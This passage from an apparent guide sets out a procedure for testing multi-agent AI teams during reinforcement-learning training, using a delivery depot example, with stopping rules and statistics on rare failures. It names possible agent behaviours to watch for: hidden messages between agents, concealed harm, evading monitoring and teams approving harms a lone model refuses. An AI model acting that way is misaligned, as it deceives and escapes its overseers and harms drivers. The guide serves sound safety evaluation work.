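3. Record how often the model approves harmful requests when it works alone, and when it works in an untrained team with and without a safety lead.
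4. Set some tests aside, and keep them away from whoever designs the training. Write down which results will stop it.

**During training**

5. Train a second copy with a fixed program as its partner, as in the comparison described earlier.
6. Repeat the measurements at regular intervals, and save a version of the agents each time. Look for unofficial messages, concealed harm and attempts to avoid monitoring.
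7. If a harmful habit becomes more common, find out which part of the training rewards it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread.

**After training**

8. Run the tests that you set aside. Compare the team with the same model working alone, with the starting model and with the second copy.
9. Repeat them with unfamiliar partners, with monitoring switched off, and with people whom the agents no longer need.
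10. Start with one depot. Give drivers a way to refuse shifts and report harm to a person, and test again whenever the agents, their partners or their rewards change.

Above all, the company should stop if the safety margin could be below zero for any serious harm. In the example above, the margin after training was 0.05, but it could be as low as −0.05 if the 95% interval for γ ran from 0.15 to 0.35. In that case, the company should stop even though its best estimate is positive. It should also stop if agents conceal harm or evade monitoring, or if the team approves serious harms that the model refuses alone and a safety lead does not correct this.

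A test that finds no failures needs many trials to show that failures are rare. If agents approve no harmful shifts in 300 independent trials, the true approval rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, a company that handles 10,000 such requests a week would approve about 100 harmful shifts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no harmful approvals.

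After stopping, the developer should return to the last version that passed and change the rewards or the makeup of the group. Training the agents on the test they failed would probably improve their score, but it could hide the problem without fixing it, as Kutasov and colleagues found with their dilemmas.
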